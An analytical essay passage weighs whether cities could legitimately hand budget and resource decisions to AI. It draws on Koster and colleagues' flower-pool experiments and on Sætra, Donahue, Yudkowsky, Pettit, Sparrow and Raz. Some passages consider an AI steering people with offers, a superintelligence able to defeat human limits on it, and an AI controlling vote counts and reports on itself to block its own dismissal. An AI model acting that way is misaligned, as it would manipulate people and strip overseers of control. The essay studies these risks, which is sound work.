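Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour to compete with the AI as referees, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. They were reluctant to give the head a low payout, and they did too little for poorer players who contributed most of what they had. The AI's win is impressive, but it beat individuals who worked alone and had only an hour's practice. The experiment did not test it against a body like a city council, whose members argue with each other and hear from the people affected.

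The votes also don't show consent to rule by AI, because players didn't know whether a referee was a person or an AI and had to learn each rule by playing under it. Their votes mostly followed their payouts, so the percentages are better evidence of whether people liked the outcomes than of perceived legitimacy. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred a human referee if they had known which was which.

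### A field of 200 flowers

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which the group could run out of money, unlike the investment game, where everyone received new coins each round regardless of how the last one went. A pool starts with 200 units, which the players see as flowers in a field. Each round, a manager divides the flowers among four players, who keep some as earnings and put the rest back. What they put back is multiplied by 1.4, but the pool can't hold more than 200. The game ends when the pool is empty or after 40 rounds, a number the players don't know.

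Suppose the manager gives each player 50 flowers. If they all keep about 14 and put back 36, the pool returns to 200, and they can repeat this indefinitely. A player who keeps all 50 gets an extra 36 immediately. The pool then refills only to 150, so under equal sharing each player's next offer falls by 12.5. She still gains in the short run because the other three players take most of the loss.

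Koster and colleagues compared an AI manager with three fixed rules, with 40 groups for each. The equal rule gave everyone a quarter of the pool, the proportional rule divided it according to what each player had put back in the previous round, and the mixed rule averaged the two. The table gives the results, with inequality measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and rises as earnings become more unequal.

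| Manager | Players' total earnings | Gini | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5%, with all four players still active |
| Mixed | Low | About 0.1 | 30%, with all four players still active |
| Proportional | Highest of the fixed rules | Just under 0.4 | 60%, never with all four |
| AI | About 150% above proportional | Just over 0.2 | 65%, of which 55% had all four |

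The low Gini under equal sharing isn't much of an achievement, because most of those groups soon had nothing left to share. The proportional rule fails by shutting players out for good. A player who puts back nothing gets nothing in the next round, so she has nothing to put back then either. Often only one player was left tending the field.

The AI also cut off players who kept too much, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, which gave them enough flowers to start contributing again. It was stricter when the pool was low and divided the flowers more equally as the pool filled up. Even so, if the figures in the last row are taken literally, only about 36% of the AI's games kept all four players to the end, and the AI did not keep significantly more players active than the mixed rule did.

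This AI aimed only for the largest total. That goal gave everything to A in the earlier example with A and B, but here it led to less inequality than the proportional rule. This is probably because the pool depended on contributions, and players with no flowers couldn't contribute. An AI running a largely automated economy might not need contributions from most people, and then it wouldn't have this reason to share.

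### An exponent of 22

The AI's policy was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues looked for a formula that behaved like it. They kept the blend of equal and proportional sharing but let it depend on R, the number of flowers in the pool:

share = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (own contribution ÷ total contributions), where w = (R/200)²².

The weight w sets how much of the pool the manager shares equally. Because the exponent is large, w stays close to zero until the pool is nearly full and then rises steeply.

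Suppose that R is 190 and that the players last put back 30, 10, 10 and 0. Then w is 0.95²², or about 0.32. The manager shares about 61 flowers equally, which gives each player 15. It divides the other 129 in proportion to contributions, so the largest contributor gets 60% of them, or 77, and the two who put back 10 get about 26 each. In total the players receive about 92, 41, 41 and 15. (Only the proportions matter. Contributions of 81, 27, 27 and 0, which would refill an emptied pool to 189, lead to almost the same division.)

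The next table applies the same contributions to pools of different sizes.

| Flowers in the pool | w | Player who put back 30 | Each player who put back 10 | Player who put back 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 102 | 37 | 4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 92 | 41 | 15 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When the field is sparse, the manager therefore shuts out a player who keeps everything, then readmits them once the others have restored the field. The delay is useful because, in simulations, managers that readmitted such players earlier could offer them too few flowers to take a proper part in the game again.

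With new groups of people, the formula and the AI both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule, with no significant difference between the two. The formula spread the money more evenly than the AI did.

### Why did players prefer the formula?

Koster and colleagues then trained new virtual players on all the games they had collected, used them to retrain the AI, and ran a final contest with 80 groups under each manager. Groups under the retrained AI earned slightly more than groups under the formula, though their earnings were less equal. But players judged the formula fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

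The experiment doesn't show that people will give up money for a manager they can understand. Each player rated only the manager they had just played under. Nobody knew that groups under the other manager were earning more, so nobody knowingly accepted a loss. The loss was also small, and players might have felt differently about a rule that cost them half their earnings.

The two groups also received different explanations of their manager. Players under the formula read that the manager would tend to give flowers to everyone when the field was full, and would favor those who put the most back when it was sparse. Players under the AI read only that it aimed to let all players make as much money as possible, a description Koster and colleagues call "intentionally less informative". Given this difference, it is unsurprising that people found the formula-based manager easier to understand.

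The fairness ratings are harder to interpret because the formula was explained better than the AI and also produced more equal results. Either difference could have made the formula seem fairer. The reported experiments don't separate the two, because no group played under the formula without its explanation or under the AI with a fuller explanation.

I think the explanation still matters, whatever caused the ratings, because it changes what a player can do. When a player's offer from the AI falls to zero, they know the manager's goal but can't tell whether this is a punishment, how long it will last or what would end it. With the formula, they can work out all three and check whether the manager has followed its own rule.

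### When people know that an algorithm decides

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) tested whether people would knowingly choose an algorithm, a question the vote experiment had left open. Their 362 participants came from a university laboratory's volunteer pool in Hamburg. Most earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. A decision-maker could then redistribute each type of token between two players. In some sessions, the players could choose whether the decision-maker would be a person or an algorithm.

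Players chose the algorithm over a human about 63% of the time. Fear of a biased human doesn't seem to explain this, because the share hardly changed when the human could see which of two paintings each player preferred. Laboratory studies commonly use such preferences to create weak group loyalties.

After seeing the decisions, participants rated the algorithm's as no less fair than the humans', but they were slightly less satisfied with the algorithm's. The way the algorithm worked may explain the lower satisfaction. Chugunova and Luhan had asked 506 people what a fair division would be, and the algorithm drew its decisions at random in proportion to their answers. If one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, it left the tokens as they were about 76% of the time and split them evenly about 22% of the time. It drew separately for each type of token, so it could reward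 effort while ignoring talent for no reason a player could find.

Participants tolerated principles they didn't share, but they reacted strongly against divisions that fitted no principle. An allocator that mirrors public opinion in this way represents everyone on average but can treat any one person arbitrarily. The allocator in this study was a simple program rather than a learning AI, and the stakes averaged about €9, so we can't infer from the 63% how many people would want an AI to set their taxes.

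### Fifty simulated neighbors

A readable formula may also be more dependable than the AI it came from. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated a network of 50 individuals instead of four sharing one pool. Each individual who cooperates contributes resources to their own pool and their neighbors' pools, and a planner divides each pool among the people connected to it. Individuals sometimes copy the strategy of a neighbor who is doing better.

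Equal sharing drove cooperation almost to zero. Proportional sharing kept about half of the population cooperating but produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In networks where a few individuals have many connections, a trained AI planner brought cooperation close to 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner with a simpler rule. The rule protects people with few connections from running out of resources, mostly rewards contributions in the middle, and shares more equally around well-connected people when resources there are plentiful. When they tested both on new networks for 20,000 steps instead of the 200 used in training, the simpler rule kept cooperation high on all four network types, while the AI planner's results deteriorated on two.

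The AI learned successfully in seven of eight training runs when it could at first imitate hand-written rules, including one modeled on Koster and colleagues' formula, and in none of eight runs without them. No humans took part in these simulations. The simulated individuals copy their neighbors according to a fixed formula, so they cannot resent a rule, talk about it or try to get around it.

### What the players could not do

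The people in the 2025 game had only slightly more freedom. They could see what everyone received and put back, but they couldn't talk, vote, make agreements or choose another manager. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that since the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, research on shared resources has emphasized how people organize themselves to look after them. In laboratory games, cooperation tends to rise when players can communicate, vote to exclude free riders or sign binding agreements. Koster and colleagues studied what a manager could achieve when players could do none of these things.

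The AI did better than fixed formulas imposed on strangers who had no means of governing themselves. The experiment didn't include a group with the same field of flowers, a chat window and the power to write its own rule, so we can't tell whether such a group would do better or worse than the AI. Separate experiments have examined whether people cooperate more under rules they chose themselves.

One result suggests that the missing powers matter. In a follow-up, groups played three games in a row, either under the retrained AI or under the proportional rule. Players under the proportional rule read that the field would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer, and that anyone who kept more could gain at the others' expense. Even with this information, they had no way to hold one another to 29%, and their earnings fell from the first game to the third, while earnings under the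 AI rose.

The AI managed these groups partly by steering them. Under the proportional rule, a player's contribution determines her next offer, but under the AI, the offer was a better predictor of what she would then put back. This suggests that the AI was coaxing people to contribute with generous offers. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) made such steering the explicit aim. Its AI repeatedly observed how simulated players adapted to its rule, then adjusted the rule to improve the whole course of their learning. In tests with 236 groups of people, it produced higher average returns than several hand-written rules. Bots had replaced many dropouts, however, and the researchers had to discard 39% of the responses, which weakens this evidence.

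Balaguer and colleagues describe "shepherding" participants toward better outcomes. Governments do something similar when they tax cigarettes, but smokers can read the tax law and campaign against it, while players in these games see only the next offer.

Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behavior will train an allocator may act differently to influence the result, and that nothing guarantees the allocator can withstand this. Volunteers who meet for half an hour have little opportunity to try, but city departments that deal with the same AI every year would have the time and the motive.

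### Why the researchers reject "AI government"

Koster and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their results "do not imply support for a form of 'AI government'". They see their method as a way to design policies and want elected officials to remain responsible for putting them into practice. The 2025 study likewise refers to "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers".

Tacchetti and colleagues add that such systems are not ready for real-world use, especially for sensitive matters such as redistributing wealth. They also call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. An allocator that maximizes votes can also neglect a minority. HCMD-zero, a later method, starts from a random rule and improves it over about seven cycles of play and voting by new groups. Researchers using it don't have to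 guess what a good rule looks like, but they still have to choose the voters.

These researchers have an advisory role in mind, and a short formula suits it because a council can read, debate and amend it. A council could start with the exponent, which Koster and colleagues set at 22 because that value earned their virtual players the most money. With an exponent of 5, the player who put back nothing in the round with 190 flowers would receive 37 instead of 15, and the largest contributor would receive about 63 instead of 92. Simulations can estimate how much less the group would earn under the more lenient formula, but the council would have to decide whether the leniency was worth the loss.

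## What would people lack if an AI managed their resources well?

Suppose the city's AI closes the $100 million shortfall better than any council could. Ambulances arrive sooner, everyone who wants a home has one, taxes are bearable, and residents have good reason to expect this to continue. Many people would say the city has lost nothing that matters.

### The case for not minding

Poverty restricts people's lives more than losing a council vote does. A family that no longer has to choose between rent and medicine has gained more control over its future than its few votes among hundreds of thousands ever gave it. Corruption would also fall, because a benevolent AI has no relatives to favor when it awards contracts. Residents who now attend budget hearings would get those evenings back.

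The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse held focus groups around the United States and ran a national survey in 1998. Their book *Stealth Democracy* (2002) reported that most Americans had strong feelings on few political issues, if any. Most probably didn't want to make political decisions, give much input to those who did, or hear all the details. They wanted democratic procedures to work like a stealth bomber, which everyone knows is there but which rarely shows up on radar.

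People did mind decision-makers who profit from their position. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think this explains why the public often seems to want more power: people see their own involvement as a way to stop politicians from doing this. An AI with no interests of its own would remove that worry. Long before anyone could build such an AI, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse warned that people would seize the first chance at "government by autopilot", and that they held back mainly because they distrusted politicians.

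But their findings support AI management only up to a point. The same Americans wanted to know that they could hold the government to account on the rare occasions when they cared to, and full delegation would take away that ability. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also think the public is wrong to believe that the common good becomes obvious once selfishness is gone. The night-shift nurse and the retired librarian, for example, want different budgets even though neither is corrupt.

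The evidence is also open to dispute. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse call it suggestive rather than conclusive, and Levine, in *who wants to deliberate?*, describes a later national survey and experiment that challenge their thesis. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also reject the old claim, made famous by John Stuart Mill, that taking part in government improves people's character. Even if they are right, people can lose something valuable that they seldom wanted to use.

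### The magical decision box

*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) presents the case for accepting AI management as an argument with three premises. The first is that politics should settle a society's fundamental values and then judge policies by them. The second is that society should carry out whichever policies do best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies in certain complex areas, such as managing the economy. The conclusion is that AI should have the power to do so in those areas.

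The third premise is an assumption, which Sætra illustrates with a "magical decision box". A society finds a box of unknown origin that accepts goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests, it clearly outperforms human experts and nobody finds a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra thinks the society would have good grounds to use it.

Sætra considers the objection that people need politics to flourish, a view often attributed to Aristotle. He replies that few people take part in politics now, and that many would happily trade hardship and activism for wealth and leisure. He adds that an AI technocracy might even lead more people to take part. Everyone would be equally free to debate the direction of society, though no one would work out the policies, and a debate about values is easier to join than one about tax schedules. His example of participation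 is WeBuildAI, a project in which the people affected helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. The project made deliveries more efficient and the results seem fairer to those people.

Sætra proposes limited delegation to an AI, with people keeping control of the goals. He also requires human oversight and a backup in case the AI fails or people want to use it less.

Sætra's division of labor is weakest where it separates values from policies. A goal as vague as "Keep the city safe and pleasant" leaves the real choices to the AI, but if residents settle every trade-off themselves, they are writing the budget again. Sætra accepts that technical issues are also political, which makes the separation harder to maintain. A city could settle the largest trade-offs by vote and leave the rest to the AI, but its residents would then still have a good deal of politics to do and less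 of the free time that made the arrangement attractive.

Sætra also sets aside the possible loss of freedom as beyond the paper's scope. He has since sounded more cautious, saying in the Pondering AI interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra* that every society mixes technocracy with democracy but should be wary of going "all out". According to a University of Oslo page, he argues that if human involvement in politics matters, it may need new and stronger defenses.

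If an AI managed resources benevolently and competently, defenses of self-government would have to hold whatever the consequences. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) calls such defenses non-instrumental.

### What a city can take credit for

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, uses AI to find out what is wrong with epistocracy, or rule by those most likely to decide correctly. Critics often object that giving educated people more votes favors certain social groups and builds in their biases. An AI belongs to no social group, though its training can give it biases. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to AI rule, so if AI rule is still wrong, the reason must be more fundamental.

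He answers that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection.

Suppose Austin's voters raised their own taxes to house everyone who sleeps outside. The city would have achieved something. If an AI allocated the same money, the same people would get the same homes, but the city would only have received a good service. Its residents could still volunteer at shelters and be proud of that as individuals. The objection therefore depends on the premises that a people can achieve things its members can't achieve separately, and that an achievement belongs to the people only if they played a large enough part in deciding on it.

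Many readers will accept both premises and still doubt that they matter much. Nobody should spend another winter outside so that a city can take credit for housing them. We install sprinklers even though they give firefighters fewer chances to be brave. Peoples have also failed morally, and the victims of segregated schools would have had little reason to value the majority's opportunity to do better.

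This reply is convincing when the AI is rescuing people from serious harm, but it becomes weaker as the stakes fall. If the city could house everyone without AI, and the AI would do it 3% more cheaply, residents might reasonably pay the difference to do it themselves.

Donahue's objection also allows some use of AI. A city that hires a builder can still say that it built the bridge. By the same reasoning, voters who decide to house everyone and let an AI find the sites have achieved something, as long as the decision was really theirs. They could not claim that achievement if the AI had also chosen the goal.

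### A gift of $250

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worries about how good management affects each person's control over their own life. *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) imagines a powerful AI whose goal is for you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will make $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250 and then leaves you alone.

Suppose an AI predicts how much you will earn and gives you whatever else you need to reach $1,000,000. If you earn $999,750, your work makes no difference to whether you reach the target, even though you seem to have earned 99.975% of the money. If the AI had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the full $1,000,000. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do.

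| The AI's policy | Your total if you work | Your total if you do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Give you a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large, yet it leaves you more in control, because every dollar you earn adds to what you have. Yudkowsky also presents the opposing view, that your effort does matter with the $250, because once you have it, you will end up with only $250 if you stop working. The disagreement is over whether to count the AI's response to its forecast of what you will do.

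The top-up resembles a welfare benefit that shrinks by one dollar for each dollar earned. Such a benefit works like a 100% tax and removes the financial reason to take a badly paid job. A city budget can have the same effect on a neighborhood. If residents raise $50,000 to keep their library open longer, an AI that aims at equal service might cut the branch's funding by $50,000 and spend the money elsewhere. That would be fair to other districts, but the residents' fundraising would have achieved nothing for their own branch.

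Yudkowsky assumes that people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do, and that strong enough help can break the link between their choices and what happens to them. His tentative solution is for the AI to improve the background rules and then leave people to run their own lives. Gravity works the same way for everyone, so people learn how it works and design airplanes accordingly instead of begging for exceptions. Similarly, stable and understandable rules would let people plan their own futures together without "meddling gods". The formula in the flower experiments was a small example, since players could work out what their next contribution would earn.

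Besides being stable, the rules have to let people's choices make some difference. A rule that tops everyone up to $1,000,000 is stable and easy to understand, but it makes effort pointless below that amount.

The main difficulty is that an AI capable of managing an economy could also forecast where each set of rules would lead. One of the essay's readers objected that the AI would then still be determining what happens to people. Yudkowsky concedes something similar in his dialogue, where the flat gift becomes troubling again if the AI chose it to bring your total to exactly $1,999,750. General rules help because a rule for a million residents can't be tailored to one of them, and if the AI keeps to it, a resident who chooses differently will get a different result.

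Rules that ignore individual circumstances also harm some people. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI might foresee a year ahead that a particular shop will fail through bad luck and still do no more than the rules provide for everyone. The proposal is therefore most attractive where the rules include a decent minimum, so that people can run their own lives without risking hunger.

The proposal doesn't require residents to write the rules, vote on them or be able to change them. An AI could choose all the rules itself and still keep its promise to leave people alone.

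### The kindly master

An AI that can keep that promise can usually also break it. According to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome, people lose freedom by being subject to such a power, even if it is never used. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for expressing political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time. The worker still depends on the employer's permission to speak.

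Pettit says someone interferes with a person by removing one of their options, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. He considers the power to interfere clearly objectionable as a form of domination when it extends to basic liberties such as speaking, moving home or having access to material resources. His "eyeball test" is whether people have enough security to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

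By this standard, it matters what the AI allocates. If it only chooses which library branch closes on Mondays, residents have little to fear. If it decides who receives housing aid or a basic income, a tenant has reason to worry about how it assesses her, even if its decisions have favored her so far. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems, including some that look fairly harmless.

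Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligence that wishes people well. He compares its subjects to the pets of kind owners, who can run around the house only because their owners let them. People would still be unfree even if the AI were certain never to want to hurt them, because it could hurt them if it wanted to. Sparrow concedes that a design that made it impossible for the AI to want this might preserve human freedom. But he doubts people could impose such a design on a superintelligence, and he warns that an AI with permanently fixed motives might have a permanently mistaken idea of what is good for us.

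The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose view Pettit explains and argues against, offers a way to resist this conclusion. Kolodny thinks people mainly object to subordination, which means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. On his view, only individual human beings can stand in that relation. If he is right, taking orders from an AI is less degrading than taking them from a duke, because the AI isn't anybody's social superior. Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power can also be objectionable, but less so.

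Republicans also have to explain why people aren't always dominated, since any group of neighbors could gang up on you if they all chose to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination". A common reply is that a crowd dominates only if it is organized, or at least ready to act together. An AI manager is ready to act, so this reply doesn't clear it of domination. But Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, in which case it would dominate the city even if the city only asked it for advice. His argument then counts against building a superintelligence, as he himself concludes, but doesn't help a city decide how much of its budget to delegate. The level of delegation does matter for AIs that people can still restrain.

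### Can an AI dominate without a will?

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) use Pettit's theory to defend automation. They argue that only an agent can dominate people, and automated systems have no will or intentions. When an official decides who gets stopped, searched or fined, citizens depend on that official's judgment even if the law is democratic. A red-light camera has no moods and doesn't expect deference, so they conclude that replacing the official with the camera makes citizens freer.

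The argument works for cameras and simple benefit rules, but it may not cover a benevolent manager. Sparks and Jayaram exempt highly advanced AI that has "something equivalent to a will", a scenario they considered remote in 2022. Republican theorists usually count something as an agent if it can act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. Current AI agents pursue goals over many steps and change their plans when something goes wrong, which at least resembles acting in this way. Pettit adds that dominators must be aware of their power, and a system that plans a whole city's spending would need an accurate picture of what it controls. An AI that also chose the goals would be even harder to describe as a mere instrument. It may not matter whether the AI is conscious, because residents would depend on its decisions either way.

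Some philosophers don't think domination needs an agent. Dorothea Gädeke locates it in laws and customs that give some people lower standing than others. A mugger in a park can overpower both men and women, but in a sexist society he can expect punishment for attacking a man, so only the women are dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses warehouses in which algorithms set workloads and cut the hours of slow workers, who usually have no way to contest the decision. Those who side with Pettit would reply that the warehouse's owners dominate its workers through the algorithm.

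If the AI has no will, people would also lack a decision-maker they could blame. Sparks and Jayaram point out that we can judge the officials who judge us. A caseworker we blame may feel ashamed and reconsider. We can criticize an automated system, but it makes no sense to resent it. Its designers are too removed to feel much of the blame, and they can often say that they didn't foresee the decision. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much this matters, since members of a society aren't as close as spouses. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) takes a firmer view and objects to replacing votes with AI partly because language models can't be meaningfully held accountable.

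The less an AI is like a person, the less it can dominate anyone, but it also makes less sense to hold it responsible. Defenders of AI management therefore can't claim both that the AI is too unlike a person to dominate anyone and that it can be held responsible.

### Who can retrain it?

Even if an AI has no will and so can't dominate anyone, the people who control it can. Suppose a company runs the city's AI and can update it overnight. An update could make the AI value library hours a little less and the company's own tax break a little more. If the company can make such changes at will, it dominates the city even if it never makes them, just as Pettit's employer dominated the worker despite never firing them.

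Sætra writes that putting AI in power also puts its creators in power to some extent, and that many of them aim to maximize profit. He thinks no group would have reason to object if the ruler were instead a magical box that nobody had made. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that individuals already have no way to hold algorithms or their developers accountable for their influence, and that nation-states struggle to do so because the companies are multinational.

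Sparks and Jayaram reply that fixed rules are an improvement even when powerful people write them, because citizens at least know how they will be treated and needn't curry favor. But they agree that this isn't enough. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, for example, and customers have no influence over the bank and can't contest its decisions, the algorithm just carries out the bankers' will. To avoid this, Sparks and Jayaram want the people's representatives to put the system in place, citizens to be able to contest its decisions, and the system to consider only factors that everyone can accept as relevant.

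Locking the AI so that nobody can retrain it would remove the company's power, but it would also prevent the city from correcting it. The city needs to be able to change the AI, and the company must not be able to change it without permission. This depends partly on the law and partly on who holds the passwords.

### Does a right to dismiss the AI solve the problem?

Pettit thinks governments can interfere with people without making them unfree. A tax isn't domination if citizens share equally in controlling the government that imposes it. In a 1997 passage that Sparrow quotes, Pettit says that people's ability to contest a decision effectively can keep it from being arbitrary. Sparrow adds that citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it. A right to dismiss the AI looks like a peaceful version of this check.

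Giving voters the right to dismiss the AI helps a great deal if they can actually use it. A manager that holds its position only while voters allow it can no longer interfere entirely at will. This arrangement is also close to what Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found people wanted, which was to ignore the government most of the time and step in when they cared. But the right has to work without the AI's cooperation. If the AI counts the votes, moves the money and writes the only reports on its own performance, voters can dismiss it only if it lets them. Pettit counts misrepresenting people's options as interference, so control over what voters know also needs to be checked.

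The majority also controls any right to dismiss the AI. If the AI wrongly refuses housing aid to one tenant but 90% of voters are happy with its budgets, she can't remove it. She needs someone who can hear her appeal and reverse the decision. Pettit's theory therefore requires individual appeals as well as a collective power to dismiss the AI. Appeals bring back some of the human discretion that Sparks and Jayaram wanted to remove, though Sparks and Jayaram suggest that another automated system could handle them.

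### Four library branches

The differences appear when the AI proposes to close four library branches and spare the mental health crisis teams. Sætra comes closest to addressing these levels of delegation directly, so the table's other entries are inferences from each argument, made on the assumption that people can still restrain the AI.

| View | Advice | Bounded delegation | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
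| Only material welfare matters | Yes, but wasteful if the council ignores good advice | Yes, but wasteful if the goals are poor | Yes |
| Sætra | Yes | Yes, with oversight and a backup | No, people must set the goals |
| Donahue | Yes | Probably, if voters make the important moral choices | No |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes, if the rules are stable and people's efforts count | Possibly, if the AI sets such rules and then keeps to them |
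| Pettit | Yes, if the council can really refuse | Yes, if residents can contest decisions and dismiss the AI | No, if the AI's choice of goals is beyond their control |

Everyone accepts some form of bounded delegation, but they would design it differently. Donahue's objection gives the city reason to hold a vote, before the AI looks for savings, on whether it owes everyone a home. Yudkowsky's argument favors a published formula for library funding, under which a branch keeps whatever its neighborhood raises. A follower of Pettit would want residents near a closed branch to be able to appeal, and the city to keep enough budget staff to carry on if voters dismissed the AI. Those staff would have almost nothing to do in a good year, and paying them would use money that could have kept a branch open.

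## Can a people legitimately hand these decisions to an AI?

A city that keeps its own budget staff can take its decisions back from an AI, but that doesn't show the AI had a right to make them. Suppose 90% of the city's voters have approved full delegation. The AI then closes four library branches and adds $120 a year to every household's water bill. One resident voted against the delegation and refuses to pay the increase.

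The resident can ask whether she has a duty to pay and whether the city may take her to court if she doesn't. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund calls the moral power to create duties by giving commands "authority", and the moral permission to enforce commands because of the process that produced them "legitimacy". The right to make binding decisions for others covers both. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse this right with public acceptance, accuracy or expertise. Even if the AI has all three, the resident still needs a reason why they would oblige her to pay.

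### Results alone

One possible reason is that whoever produces the best results has the right to rule. The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy* (2003), holds that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. On this view, if an AI that does better becomes feasible, democracy loses its justification, and the resident can't complain merely because her vote no longer counts.

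Arneson's view makes more sense given that voting gives people power over others. When residents vote for lower taxes, a tenant may lose her housing aid. According to *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, an unsigned commentary on Arneson, he thinks that only good results can justify a right to significant power over other people's lives. A surgeon has no right to operate just because operating matters to him. If voting is similar, people have no basic right to vote.

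Danaher objects that caring only about outcomes could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. As he recognizes, an instrumentalist can count the witnesses' suffering as one of the outcomes. But the instrumentalist must then say how much that suffering counts, and a decision-maker's results can't settle this, because judging those results already requires an answer.

Even with an agreed standard, the better decision-maker may not produce the better result. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, points out that the available options may depend on who is choosing. Suppose the AI has two plans, worth 8 and 6 by that standard, and picks the 8. If an elected council were choosing instead, residents might agree to staff the libraries at weekends because they had a part in the decision. If that gives the council plans worth 10 and 9, it can pick the worse one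 and still do better than the AI.

Some evidence suggests that people value a say mainly for what it gets them. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organizations on a list of ten. By default, the recipient was random, but participants could pay a little to give their votes some influence. The more influence they stood to gain, the more they would pay. But most also expected, correctly, that they would find other people's choices acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say in order to steer the money. This evidence concerns perceived legitimacy and can't establish whether anyone may take that say away.

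Arneson's comparison with feasible alternatives also has the awkward consequence that the AI's claim to rule can grow stronger even if its budgets never improve. This happens if the city's staff lose the ability to write a budget, because every alternative is then worse than it was in the first year. An instrumentalist can say that the city should have counted this loss before it delegated, but once the loss has happened, the theory supports the AI's claim.

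### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also cares about results, but he asks what following an authority does for each person under it. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he describes the problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", has three main conditions, which Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out:

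- Normal justification: by following the authority, a person acts better on the reasons she already has than she would by relying on her own judgment.
- Independence: on the matter in question, acting well on those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
- Dependence: the authority bases its instructions on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it instructs.

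The resident already has reason to help her neighbors reach a hospital in time. Alone, she can't tell whether her $120 would do more for ambulances or for road repairs, or whether enough other people will contribute. If she helps them more by paying what the AI asks than by deciding for herself, the AI meets the condition of normal justification for that part of the budget. On Raz's account, its instruction then gives her both a new consideration and a reason not to act on her own contrary reasoning, much as a driver who trusts a navigation system stops questioning each turn.

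Raz's independence condition limits the authority an AI could have. An AI might predict better than a person could which of two potential spouses would make them happier, but that wouldn't give it authority to choose one. Raz's main concern here is autonomy. People partly create what is valuable in their own lives by committing themselves to projects, causes and relationships, and they can't do that if someone else makes the commitments.

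For much of a city budget, making the right decision matters more than making it oneself. Deciding where to park the ambulances doesn't make anyone the author of her life, and mistakes there kill people. Other items are harder to classify. If the city has money left over for either a music festival or a botanical garden, part of the point may be that residents choose what sort of city they live in. But Raz's autonomy belongs to individuals, and no individual decides about the festival now. His condition therefore protects the city's choice only if a people can also be the author of its life. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) assumes that it can, but acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether groups are agents at all.

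In 2006 Raz added the requirement that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. An AI that was the best allocator would then lack authority if residents had no reliable way to find that out. They wouldn't have to understand how it worked, so Sætra's sealed decision box could meet this requirement after enough testing. Kirby doubts that the requirement fits with the rest of Raz's work and thinks Raz has to choose whether to keep it. It supports Raz's claim that people who obey an authority still rely on their own judgment, because they judge who deserves obedience. But Raz also thinks a government may promote what is truly good even when citizens have false beliefs about it, and to hold that view he must drop the requirement. The AI could then have authority over people who had every reason to doubt its legitimacy.

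The city also has only one budget for people with different priorities. In *Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Daniel Viehoff argues that when citizens hold different values, they normally have either no reason to make a policy of obeying experts or reason to obey different ones. The night-shift nurse might do best by following an AI that puts clinics first, while the retired librarian might do best by following a different AI.

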